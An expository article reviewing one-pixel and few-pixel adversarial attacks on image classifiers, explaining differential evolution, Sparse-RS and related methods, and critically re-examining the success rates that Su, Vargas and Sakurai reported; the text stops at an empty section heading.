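# One-pixel attacks on image classifiers and the arms race between attacks and defences

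## What an adversarial image is and how its change is measured

A one-pixel attack changes the colour of a single pixel in an image so that an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, gives the wrong answer. A person still sees the same cat or ship, perhaps with an odd dot on it. An adversarial example is any input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers were developing ways to make such inputs, and defences against them, well before anyone tried changing only one pixel. The one-pixel attack changes the fewest pixels possible, but the change is rather large by other common measures, which affects how an attacker can search for the pixel and which defences can be said to cover it.

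### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a colour picture as three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale these values from 0 to 1, so a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and a white one is (1, 1, 1). A picture of h by w pixels is then a list of 3hw numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 3hw dimensions.

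The research repeatedly uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition built on it, which covers hundreds of object categories and millions of images. Attack papers mostly use 1,000 classes and resize the photographs to a common size, often 224 by 224 or 227 by 227, or a little over 50,000 pixels each.

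The classifiers in question are neural networks. A network computes one score, or logit, for each class from the colour values, using a large set of weights that training has fixed. A last step called softmax turns the scores z₁ to zₘ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Suppose a network with only three classes gives a picture of a cat the scores 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. The probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%, so the answer is "cat".

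An attacker tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. In the example, the margin is 4 − 3 = 1. The attack succeeds when the margin is negative, as it would be with scores of 3.4 for cat and 3.6 for dog. Images whose two leading scores tie form the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the network's answer switches from one class to another. An attack has to move a correctly classified image across this surface.

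The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each colour value, and each slope is the rate at which the margin rises or falls as that value increases. If the slope for a pixel's blue value is −0.5, raising that value by 0.1 should lower the margin by about 0.05. The predicted effect of changing many values at once is the sum of each change multiplied by its slope. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all 3,072 slopes in a single backward pass, but it needs access to the network's weights. The predictions are reliable only for small changes.

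### How the subject began

*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) traces the subject back to spam filters, which senders evaded by adding characters to their messages, and to gradient-based attacks by Biggio and others on simpler learning systems.

The name "adversarial" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took a picture that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network assign it a different class of their choice. They succeeded for every sample on every network they studied, with barely visible changes. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

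A comparison on handwritten digits in the same paper shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes tailored to the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled the five others in the comparison between 2% and 29% of the time, so the weakness partly carried over from one network to another.

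Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the cost, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, with respect to the picture. It then moves every colour value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the cost:

change = ε · sign(gradient of the cost)

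A convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered CIFAR-10 test images when ε was 0.1 and the images were rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. Goodfellow and his colleagues attributed the errors to the largely linear way in which networks add up many small inputs. Their method also took little enough computation to make adversarial training practical, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

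### What the attacker may do

No classifier can withstand an attacker who can replace a picture of a ship with a picture of a cat. A claim about robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the limits on what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one nobody could refute the claim.

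An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because the network has to give one particular wrong class. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, ran nine targeted attacks on each of their main CIFAR-10 test images, one for every wrong class, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked.

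A white-box attack uses the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attack sees only the model's outputs, which it obtains through queries, each of which is one run of the model on an image the attacker has chosen. The outputs can be the full list of probabilities or only the winning label. With probabilities, an attacker can see that "cat" has fallen from 71% to 65% and keep going in that direction, whereas the label alone stays "cat" until the attack succeeds. Su and his co-authors assume access to the probabilities. A model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands every black-box attack within it, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the converse does not hold.

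The altered picture must usually stay within a set distance of the original. This limit is meant to keep the change small enough that the true class stays the same, so a new answer from the model must be a mistake. Whether the limit achieves this depends on how the distance is measured.

### Three distances

Carlini and Wagner set out the three in common use.

- L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, however much each one changes.
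- L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change in every colour value, add up the squares and take the root.
- L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single colour value, however many values change.

A few-pixel attack, also called a sparse attack, works under an L0 limit: it may change at most k of the n pixels in an image, each to any colour. The one-pixel attack is the case k = 1. Most other work uses L-infinity or L2 limits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, allows an L-infinity distance of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is 8 steps on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary image files. Its L2 limit for the same images is 0.5, and its L-infinity limit for ImageNet is 4/255.

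An attacker can change a CIFAR-10 image by turning a single black pixel white or by shifting each of the image's 3,072 colour values by the full 8/255.

| Distance | One black pixel turned white | Every colour value shifted by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 1 | 1,024 |
| L2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 8/255 ≈ 0.03 |

The two changes have practically the same Euclidean length, so a one-pixel change is not necessarily small by this measure. The single-pixel change alters only three numbers, while the other alters 3,072, yet its length is more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Black to white is the extreme case, but even a mid-grey pixel, which has the least room to move, can move 0.87 by becoming pure white or pure black.

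The near-tie depends on the size of the image, and a one-pixel attack is much more limited on a large photograph. At 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every value by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, while changing one pixel still gives at most 1.73. One pixel's share of the image also falls, from 0.098% of a CIFAR-10 image to about 0.002% of a 227 by 227 image.

The length of a change also affects how accurately the gradient predicts its effect. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that the prediction can be off by at most λ/2 times the squared length of the change, where λ limits how fast the gradient varies along the way. For a tiny step, this error is negligible. For a pixel with three colour values that may go anywhere on the scale, the squared length can be as much as 3, so the error can reach 3λ/2, which may well exceed the predicted gain. Methods built on small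 steps, such as the fast gradient sign method, therefore do not simply carry over to single pixels.

An L-infinity limit keeps the altered image within a small box around the original, so it can move a little in every direction. Su and colleagues describe the few-pixel attack as the opposite, because it can move the image in only a few directions but as far as the range of pixel values allows. They picture the one-pixel case as a set of lines that cross at the original image, one for each pixel. This is exact for greyscale images, but a pixel in a colour image has three values, so each line becomes a cube. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 of these cubes.

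Published figures can be hard to compare because papers count changes differently. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. Other papers count each colour value separately, so a budget of 24 might mean 24 whole pixels or as few as 8. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a black-box few-pixel attack, treats these as two threat models that cannot be compared directly.

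None of the three distances matches human perception very well. A single white pixel on a dark background is easy to spot, even though it is the smallest possible change in L0 distance. Few-pixel attacks require only that the viewer can still tell what the picture shows, not that the change be invisible.

### Counting successes

Two scores summarise an attack's results. The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and under attack. For example, if a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack on those 950 flips 190, the success rate is 190 out of 950, or 20%, and the robust accuracy is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. Papers differ on which images they include in the success rate. Many include only images that the model classified correctly before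 the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that some count any change of answer, even on images the model had already misclassified.

Strictly defined, robust accuracy counts only the images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change, and there are usually too many changes to check. A single CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion one-pixel variants (1,024 positions times 16.8 million colours) and more than 10²⁰ two-pixel variants. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find changes that the first one missed. Counting the correctly classified images that have a certificate, a proof that no change within the limit alters the model's answer for that image, gives a lower bound.

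Under the L-infinity limit of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 model in an early edition of the RobustBench ranking, from March 2021, had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a high of 75.28% among 98 ranked models. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so the protection reduces accuracy somewhat and still leaves about a quarter of the images open to attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes that this is the right test, arguing that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that the benchmark's attacks produce, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over to larger ones.

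The 75.28% figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle single-pixel changes, because turning a black pixel white moves three colour values by 1, about 32 times the limit under which the benchmark tested the model. Under Carlini and colleagues' rules, a one-pixel attack that fooled such a model would not count as breaking its defence, because its developers never claimed that the defence covered changes of that kind.

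## The one-pixel attack and what it achieved

Su, Vargas and Sakurai made one-pixel attacks well known with a paper in October 2017, but they were not the first to try changing a single pixel. Ten months earlier, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) had shown in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* that altering one pixel could often make a network misclassify an image, particularly when they set the pixel to values that no real picture contains. Su, Vargas and Sakurai kept to ordinary colours, replaced random guesses with a systematic search and reported how often it succeeded. Their best-known result, a success rate of about 70%, comes from a set of test images that makes the attack look considerably stronger than it is.

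### Single pixels before 2017

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing that pixel alone makes the network misclassify the image. They worked with normalised images, whose colour values can be negative or positive. To test a pixel, they picked one at random and replaced each of its three values with p or −p, keeping the original sign, so that −0.4 became −p and 0.7 became p. They then ran the network and checked whether the label had changed. The test uses neither gradients nor probabilities.

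The two researchers drew 1,000 test images from each of several datasets and kept those that the network classified correctly. In each image they tried changing randomly chosen pixels, half as many as the image contained (512 for CIFAR-10). With p set to 100, almost 80% of the pixels they tried on CIFAR-10 images were critical. But normalised values usually lie between about -3 and 3, so a value of 100 is not really a colour. A much weaker change, with p = 1, still altered the classification in some cases, from car to truck and from cat to dog. Critical pixels were less common in images of 96 by 96 pixels, and for ImageNet photographs the researchers changed random sets of 50 pixels instead.

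Their main attack kept all values within the valid range but changed more pixels. It started by testing a random 10% of the pixels one at a time, to see how far changing each one lowered the probability of the true class. It then changed the five most effective pixels and searched small squares around them in the next round, for up to 150 rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network, this raised the error rate from about 17% to 97.89%, with changes to about 33 pixels per image. Training on such images improved resistance to new attacks by only 1% to 2%.

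Su and colleagues cite this paper as the only earlier work to mention one-pixel changes. It plots success rates for four datasets, so their statement that it has no quantitative results on such changes is a little unfair. However, it does not search for the best pixel and colour, or limit the changed pixel to the valid range.

### The problem to solve

Su and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original image and e the change to it, with one entry for each pixel. Let f_adv(x + e) be the probability that the network gives the altered image for the class the attacker wants. A targeted attack then has to

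maximise f_adv(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ k

where ‖e‖₀ is the L0 distance between the two images and k is 1. For their untargeted attack on ImageNet pictures, the researchers instead minimised the probability of the true class.

The attacker has to find both a position and a colour. Positions are whole numbers, so they have no gradient. The colour does have one, but a black-box attacker cannot compute it, and there are far too many possible changes to try them all. Su and colleagues therefore chose differential evolution, which can improve a guess using only the network's output probabilities.

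### Differential evolution

Storn and Price (1997) developed the method in *Differential Evolution* for functions that have many local minima and no usable gradient. A local minimum is a point that no small step improves, even though a better solution may lie elsewhere. The method keeps a population of candidate solutions and creates new ones by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to a third. When the candidates are far apart, these differences are large and the search covers a wide area. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer, so no one has to set a step size in advance.

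Each candidate in the one-pixel attack consists of five numbers: the pixel's x and y coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search on a CIFAR-10 image runs as follows.

1. Create 400 candidates. Draw their positions evenly from the 32 by 32 grid and their colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
2. Make 400 copies of the image, apply one candidate to each and run the network on all of them. A candidate's fitness is the probability of the target class.
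3. For each candidate, the parent, pick three members of the population at random and combine them into a child: child = r₁ + F · (r₂ − r₃), where F is 0.5.
4. Run the network on the image altered by the child. If the child is fitter than its parent, it takes the parent's place. Otherwise the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for at most 100 generations, but stop early if the probability of the target class exceeds 50%.

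The untargeted attack on ImageNet searches for a pixel change that lowers the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, and it stops early when that probability falls below 5%.

Storn and Price's version also has a crossover step, which mixes some of the parent's numbers into the child. Su and colleagues left this out but kept the one-to-one contest between parent and child, which helps to preserve variety. A mediocre candidate in a corner of the image competes only with a single child, not with the best candidate in the population, so the search is less likely to settle on the first promising pixel it finds.

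The formula printed in the 2017 paper has a plus sign where step 3 has a minus, so it adds r₂ and r₃ instead of subtracting one from the other. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. Storn and Price use a difference, as does *Comparison of statistical sampling methods with ScannerBit, the GAMBIT scanning module* (2017), which describes the same variant. Positions in the starting population average 16.5, so the printed formula would put the average child at 16.5 + 0.5 × (16.5 + 16.5) = 33, just outside a 32-pixel image. It would also raise the average colour value to 256, when the maximum is 255. The follow-up paper *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) prints the same sum, but its explanation refers to the difference between the two candidates.

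### One generation by hand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker wants a network to label a picture of a cat as a dog. One of the 400 candidates turns the pixel at (20, 9) green, and the network then assigns "dog" a probability of 12%. To create a child to compete with this candidate, the algorithm picks three others at random.

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
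| Parent | 20 | 9 | 40 | 200 | 90 |
| r₁ | 12 | 18 | 230 | 60 | 40 |
| r₂ | 16 | 22 | 250 | 120 | 30 |
| r₃ | 10 | 14 | 190 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.5 × (r₂ − r₃) | 3 | 4 | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Child: r₁ + 0.5 × (r₂ − r₃) | 15 | 22 | 260 | 110 | 20 |

A red value of 260 is impossible, so the program cuts it to 255, and the child is an orange dot at (15, 22). In other cases the program also has to round a position to a whole pixel.

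The attacker restores the original cat picture, adds only the orange dot and runs the network. If "dog" gets 31%, the orange dot replaces its parent, the green dot, which got only 12%. If the next parent in the list has 35% and its child reaches only 22%, the attacker keeps the parent and discards the child.

A generation is complete after 400 such contests, which take 400 queries. Each place in the population then holds a candidate at least as good as before. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 41% for the best candidate, the search continues for another generation, with children drawn from a somewhat better population. If the probability reaches 52% for any candidate, the search stops, because no other class can have a higher probability. In the runs that Su and colleagues plotted, the probability of the true class sometimes fell smoothly from generation to generation and sometimes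 dropped abruptly.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three common types of network trained on CIFAR-10: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. The networks classified 85% to 88% of unaltered images correctly, which was modest even then. For each network, the researchers picked 500 random images from the competition website Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set. They later repeated the experiment on the original test set, with 500 images for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

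| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle set, targeted success | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Kaggle set, untargeted success | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle set, mean confidence | 79.40% | 75.02% | 65.25% |
| Original set, targeted success | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Original set, untargeted success | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original set, mean confidence (untargeted) | 56.57% | 60.08% | 53.58% |

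Confidence here is the probability that the network gave to the wrong class, averaged over the successful attacks.

The abstract reports a success rate of 68.36%, the mean of the three untargeted results on the Kaggle set. This figure changed as the paper was revised. In the first abstract, from October 2017, Su and colleagues gave 73.8% with a mean confidence of 98.7%. They later reduced these to 70.97% and 97.47%, and the 2019 journal version gives 67.97% and 74.03%. The success rate fell by only a few points across these versions, but the networks' mean confidence in their wrong answers was no longer close to 100%. The abstract says that the original test set shows "the same vulnerability" but omits the mean success rate for that set, which is about 30%, less than half the Kaggle figure.

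### Why the figure near 70% is too high

The Kaggle set differs from the CIFAR-10 test set. According to *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, a tutorial on the competition, it contains 300,000 images, but only 10,000 count towards a contestant's score. The organisers added the other 290,000 to make it harder to cheat by labelling the test set by hand. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 17 scored images. Su and colleagues found duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures in the set, some with a few random bad pixels. They regard this as a realistic test, since images in practical use can also contain noise. But a network tends to classify degraded images with a smaller margin of confidence, which makes it easier for a one-pixel change to alter the result.

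The way successes were counted also favours the attack. On the Kaggle set, the researchers attacked every image they had drawn, including those the network had misclassified, and used the network's original prediction in place of the true class. Any change in the prediction therefore counted as a success. If a network classified a blurred frog as a bird and altering one pixel changed the prediction to "frog", the attack counted as a success even though the network was now right. On the original test set, they attacked only correctly classified images, so each success there is a new mistake.

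An untargeted attack on the Kaggle set also had nine chances to succeed, one for each wrong class, but this explains little of the gap. When Su and colleagues used the same method on the original set, the nine targeted attacks together gave untargeted success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%. A single search that directly attacked the true class gave similar rates, shown in the table as 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%.

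The two experiments differed in more than their images. The researchers made small changes to AllConv and NiN before the second experiment. They also gave its targeted attacks a smaller budget, with 300 candidates and at most 50 generations, which may account for part of the steep fall in targeted success. VGG16 went from being the hardest network to attack to almost as vulnerable as NiN, which suggests that the choice of images affects the networks differently. The figures from the original set are the relevant ones for the usual question of how often changing one pixel turns a right answer into a wrong one.

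With 500 images, sampling error alone in those figures is about 4 percentage points either way. The figures are also lower bounds for these networks, and Su and colleagues expected more candidates or generations to raise them.

"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" overstates its results when it compares the attack with earlier methods. It lists one-pixel success rates of 35.20% for NiN and 31.40% for VGG next to almost 98% for Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search, which changed about 30 pixels. It then concludes that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", although about two-thirds of the images in its own one-pixel results withstood the attack. The figures also measure slightly different things, because the local-search results are error rates on the whole test set, including images that the network misclassified before the attack.

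### AlexNet and larger images

For ImageNet, the researchers attacked AlexNet with 150 randomly chosen photographs, resized to 227 by 227 pixels. These have about 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, but the researchers kept the same limits on candidates and generations. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of the images, or about 24 of them. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 23%.

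The mean confidence was only 22.91%. A class can rank first with such a low probability when the network spreads the rest over the 999 others. Su and colleagues attribute the low confidence to their fitness function, which rewarded candidates for lowering the probability of the true class but not for raising that of any particular wrong one. AlexNet was also a fairly weak classifier by the standards of 2017, and it was only 57.26% accurate in their tests. The experiment shows that altering one pixel out of more than 50,000 can change an ImageNet network's classification, but not that it can do so reliably or that a stronger network would be equally vulnerable.

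### Three and five pixels

Allowing the attack to change more pixels made it more successful. With three pixels, it changed AllConv's classification on 86.53% of the Kaggle images, compared with 68.71% for one pixel. The targeted success rate roughly doubled, from 19.82% to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34% untargeted and 44.00% targeted, but the paper identifies the network as AllConv in the text and as NiN in the results caption.

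If it was AllConv, the two extra pixels did not increase untargeted success. In principle, five pixels can never be worse than three, because the attacker can leave two unchanged. But the difference between 86.53% and 86.34% is only about one image in 500, and a five-pixel candidate has 25 numbers to optimise instead of 15. All these results come from the Kaggle set, so they overstate success in the same way as the one-pixel results.

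The one-pixel attack usually changes the pixel's colour substantially. The average change per colour channel was between 123 and 145 on the CIFAR-10 networks and 158 on AlexNet, out of a possible 255.

In the 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues tried to make the change less visible by spreading it over five pixels and adding a term to the fitness function that penalised large colour changes. They report untargeted success rates of 72.29% on NiN, 78.24% on AllConv and 61.28% on VGG16, with average changes of only 15 to 23 per channel. On AlexNet the success rate was 31.87%, about twice that of the one-pixel attack. They argue that an attacker who can change one pixel can usually change five, so there is little practical reason to use only one. The one-pixel attack remains useful as an extreme test of how much a tiny part of an image can influence a network's output.

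### Which classes fail most often

The successful attacks caused some mistakes much more often than others. On the Kaggle images, changing one pixel often changed the label from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to car. Dogs and cats were also a vulnerable pair on the original test set. For most pairs of classes, the attack worked about as often in one direction as in the other.

Ships were an exception. On the original set, the attack often made networks classify ships as aeroplanes but rarely the reverse. In the Kaggle experiment, it was easy to make NiN misclassify ships but hard to make it classify other images as ships. The exceptions differed between networks, so an attacker could not rely on those found on one network when attacking another.

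The attack's success varied widely between images, which the average success rate does not show. Every attempt failed on many images, but the attack could get others misclassified as several different classes. On the Kaggle set, the average image could be misclassified as about two of the nine wrong classes. In one unusual case, changing a single pixel in a picture of a dog could make AllConv give any of the nine wrong answers, each with nearly 100% confidence.

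### Does the search do better than guessing?

Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random search, which repeatedly changes a random pixel to a random colour. Random search succeeded on 49.70% of the Kaggle images against AllConv, 41.72% against NiN and 15.57% against VGG16. Differential evolution's success rates were higher by 19, 31 and 48 percentage points respectively.

How impressive this is depends on the number of random tries, and the paper gives two different numbers. It first describes 100 tries per image, then reports 80,000 evaluations for both methods. If the random search had only 100 tries, the comparison favoured differential evolution, which usually used thousands of queries. It would also mean that effective pixels are common on AllConv. A hundred random changes have an even chance of fooling a network if only about 0.7% of an image's possible one-pixel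 changes work. With 80,000 tries, effective changes could be hundreds of times rarer and produce the same success rate.

VGG16 is the most informative case. Random search left 84% of its images unaffected, which made it look much more robust than the other two networks. The better search changed VGG16's answer on 63.53% of images, not far below the rate for AllConv, because it found effective pixels that random guesses rarely hit.

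### What an attack costs

Successful attacks took an average of 12,400 queries on NiN, 16,000 on AllConv, 20,000 on VGG16 and 25,600 on AlexNet, or between 31 and 64 generations of 400 queries each. The AllConv average is about one-millionth of the queries needed to try every possible one-pixel change to a CIFAR-10 image.

A failed attack takes more queries, about 40,000, because it runs through all 100 generations. On the Kaggle set, an image on which all nine targeted attacks failed took about 360,000. This matters little to a researcher who can run a copy of the network as often as necessary, but an attacker using someone else's online service would have to pay for the queries or stay within a usage limit. The thousands of nearly identical pictures might also attract attention, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already suggested that a defender could analyse incoming queries to stop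 this kind of attack. Later methods need far fewer queries, which reduces both obstacles.

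## Cheaper searches and attacks on a few pixels

The easiest way to save queries is to try fewer colours. If the margin changed linearly with a pixel's red value, the best red value would always be at one end of the scale, 0 or 255. The same would hold for green and blue, leaving only eight colours to try: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. Trying all eight at every pixel takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and about 412,000 on a 227 by 227 pixel photograph.

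On CIFAR-10, this exhaustive search takes fewer queries than differential evolution, which averaged 12,400 to 20,000 per successful attack in Su and colleagues' tests. It also covers all nine wrong classes in one pass, because every query returns the probabilities of all ten classes. On a large photograph, it takes about 16 times as many queries as differential evolution averaged per successful attack on AlexNet.

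The margin does not actually change linearly with colour, so an intermediate colour may work where all eight extremes fail. An exhaustive search of the extremes that finds nothing does not prove that the image withstands every one-pixel change.

An attacker can stop at the first success, so the order of the trials matters. If only one of the 8,192 trials would work, an attacker who tries them in random order needs about 4,100 queries on average. If nine would work, the average falls to about 820. Trying promising pixels and colours first would lower it further.

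### A program that orders the trials

*One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduced OPPSLA, a tool that generates the ordering rules automatically. It starts from a sketch, an attack program with some parts left blank. The fixed part tries candidate changes one at a time until the classifier's answer changes. The blanks are filled with conditions on the image's pixels and the classifier's output that determine which candidates come next.

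A made-up example of such a condition is "if turning this pixel white cut the probability of the true class by more than 5 percentage points, try its neighbours next". The order in which pixels are tried then adapts to the results for each image.

OPPSLA fills in the blanks using a classifier and a set of training images. It searches for conditions that keep the number of queries low, using a random method inspired by the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Each step of that algorithm randomly changes the current solution. The search always keeps a change that improves the solution and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, so that it does not get stuck on the first fairly good solution it finds.

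*One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* reports a state-of-the-art success rate on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, often with about a tenth as many queries as existing attacks. A tenth of Su and colleagues' averages would be roughly 1,200 to 2,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, which is within the limit of a few thousand that Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen consider realistic for many attackers.

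Writing the program also takes queries, because OPPSLA has to test its drafts on the training images, so the method makes most sense for someone who plans to attack many pictures. These queries matter less because the finished programs also work on other classifiers, and an attacker could prepare one on a private network and use it against someone else's. Only the search strategy carries over, so the program still has to query the new classifier about each picture, but differential evolution has to start every search from scratch.

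OPPSLA has not replaced the older method. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies from 2017 to 2026 and found that most attacks still relied on differential evolution.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Query counts can be misleading when they cover only successful attacks. *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares the original one-pixel attack with a search based on simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse, but less often as it goes on. When only successes are counted, the original attack appears to need far fewer queries, with an average of 829 against 2,189 for simulated annealing.

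But the original attack succeeded only on the easiest images. It reduced the network's accuracy from 83% to 72%, while the annealing search reduced it to 13%. Including failed attempts, the original attack used an average of 11,032 queries and the annealing search 3,598. A small part of this reduction came from starting the annealing search at pixels suggested by another attack. With a random start, it used an average of 4,096 queries.

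The accuracy figures may be unreliable. A drop from 83% to 13% is hard to reconcile with the roughly 30% success rate that Su and colleagues found on correctly classified images. The paper also gives 13% in one comparison and 11% in another for what appears to be the same run.

### From one pixel to several

Exhaustive search is impractical when the attacker can change several pixels. If each changed pixel takes one of the eight extreme colours, a CIFAR-10 image has about 34 million two-pixel variants and about 3 × 10¹⁷ five-pixel variants. The five-pixel list is too long for any ordering of the trials to help much.

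The first attacks on only a few pixels used gradients to narrow down which pixels to change. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2016, estimates which pixels most affect the classifier's output, changes the most promising ones and repeats. SparseFool, from 2019, treats the decision boundary near the image as flat and looks for a change to a few pixels that moves the image across it.

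*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced two more methods, PGD₀ and CornerSearch. PGD₀ takes a gradient step that changes every pixel and then keeps only the k largest changes. CornerSearch uses no gradients and instead tries the extreme colours at every pixel, then combines the most damaging changes. Croce and colleagues point out that one part of CornerSearch alone takes eight queries per pixel. In their ImageNet tests, they allowed it 600,000 queries, compared with 10,000 for each of the other black-box attacks.

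*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all few-pixel attacks as forms of local search. The attack's state consists of k pixels and a new colour for each. A proposal rule suggests a different state, usually by swapping some of the pixels for others, and an acceptance rule determines whether the attack moves to it. The main attacks in current use differ in both rules, but the acceptance rule matters more.

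### Sparse-RS

Croce and colleagues' black-box attack, Sparse-RS, is the simplest of these searches. It works as follows.

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours and replace them with the same number of new ones. Choose the new pixels at random and give them random extreme colours.
3. Query the model. If the loss has fallen, keep the new set of pixels. Otherwise go back to the old one.
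4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, exchanging fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out.

The loss in step 3 measures how far the attack is from success, and for ordinary models it is the margin. The standard settings for these models start by exchanging 30% of the pixels at once, or 15 out of 50. The exchanges get smaller as the search goes on, so it explores widely at first and makes fine adjustments later.

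Using this blind procedure with 150 pixels, or about 0.3% of a photograph, Croce and colleagues fooled an ImageNet VGG network on every image they attacked. The attack needed 171 queries on average, but the median was 25 because a few images needed many more. With 50 pixels, the success rate was still almost 100%. Differential evolution needed far more queries on AlexNet, but much of the difference comes from the larger number of pixels in Croce and colleagues' attack, not from its better search.

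Sparse-RS also did better than versions of JSMA and PGD₀ that estimate the gradient from queries, for every number of pixels Croce and colleagues tried.

Two later black-box attacks reportedly succeed more often than Sparse-RS. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe report a much higher success rate for their BruSLeAttack on ImageNet within 10,000 queries. Williams (2023), in *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation*, returns to a population of candidates, as in differential evolution, and reports a higher success rate with fewer changed pixels.

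### Attacks that follow the gradient

Gradients ought to be better than guessing, but the choice of which pixels to change has no gradient to follow.

Sparse-PGD avoids this by giving every pixel a continuous score for how strongly it belongs in the set. It alternates between adjusting these scores and adjusting the colours, using gradient steps for both, and draws a new set when progress stalls. One version uses a projected gradient and the other an unprojected gradient, and neither is stronger on every model. Both move to each new state even if the loss has become worse.

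Another attack, σ-zero, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation. The exact count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes, but the approximation has a slope that the attack can use to search for the smallest number of changes that fools the model. It is at some disadvantage in tests with a fixed pixel limit, because it is not designed around that limit and it minimises changed colour values rather than changed pixels.

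GreedyPixel works through the pixels one at a time, in an order based on the gradient at the original image. It tests each change on the target model, so an attacker without access to that model's weights can take the order from a substitute model. However, it never revises the order, even though a pixel's effect can depend on which others the attack has already changed.

Because these methods fail on different images, researchers commonly measure few-pixel robustness with a combination called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs Sparse-RS and both versions of sparse-PGD, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. This is more reliable than any one of them, but takes a lot of computation.

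### Why the gradient misjudges a whole pixel

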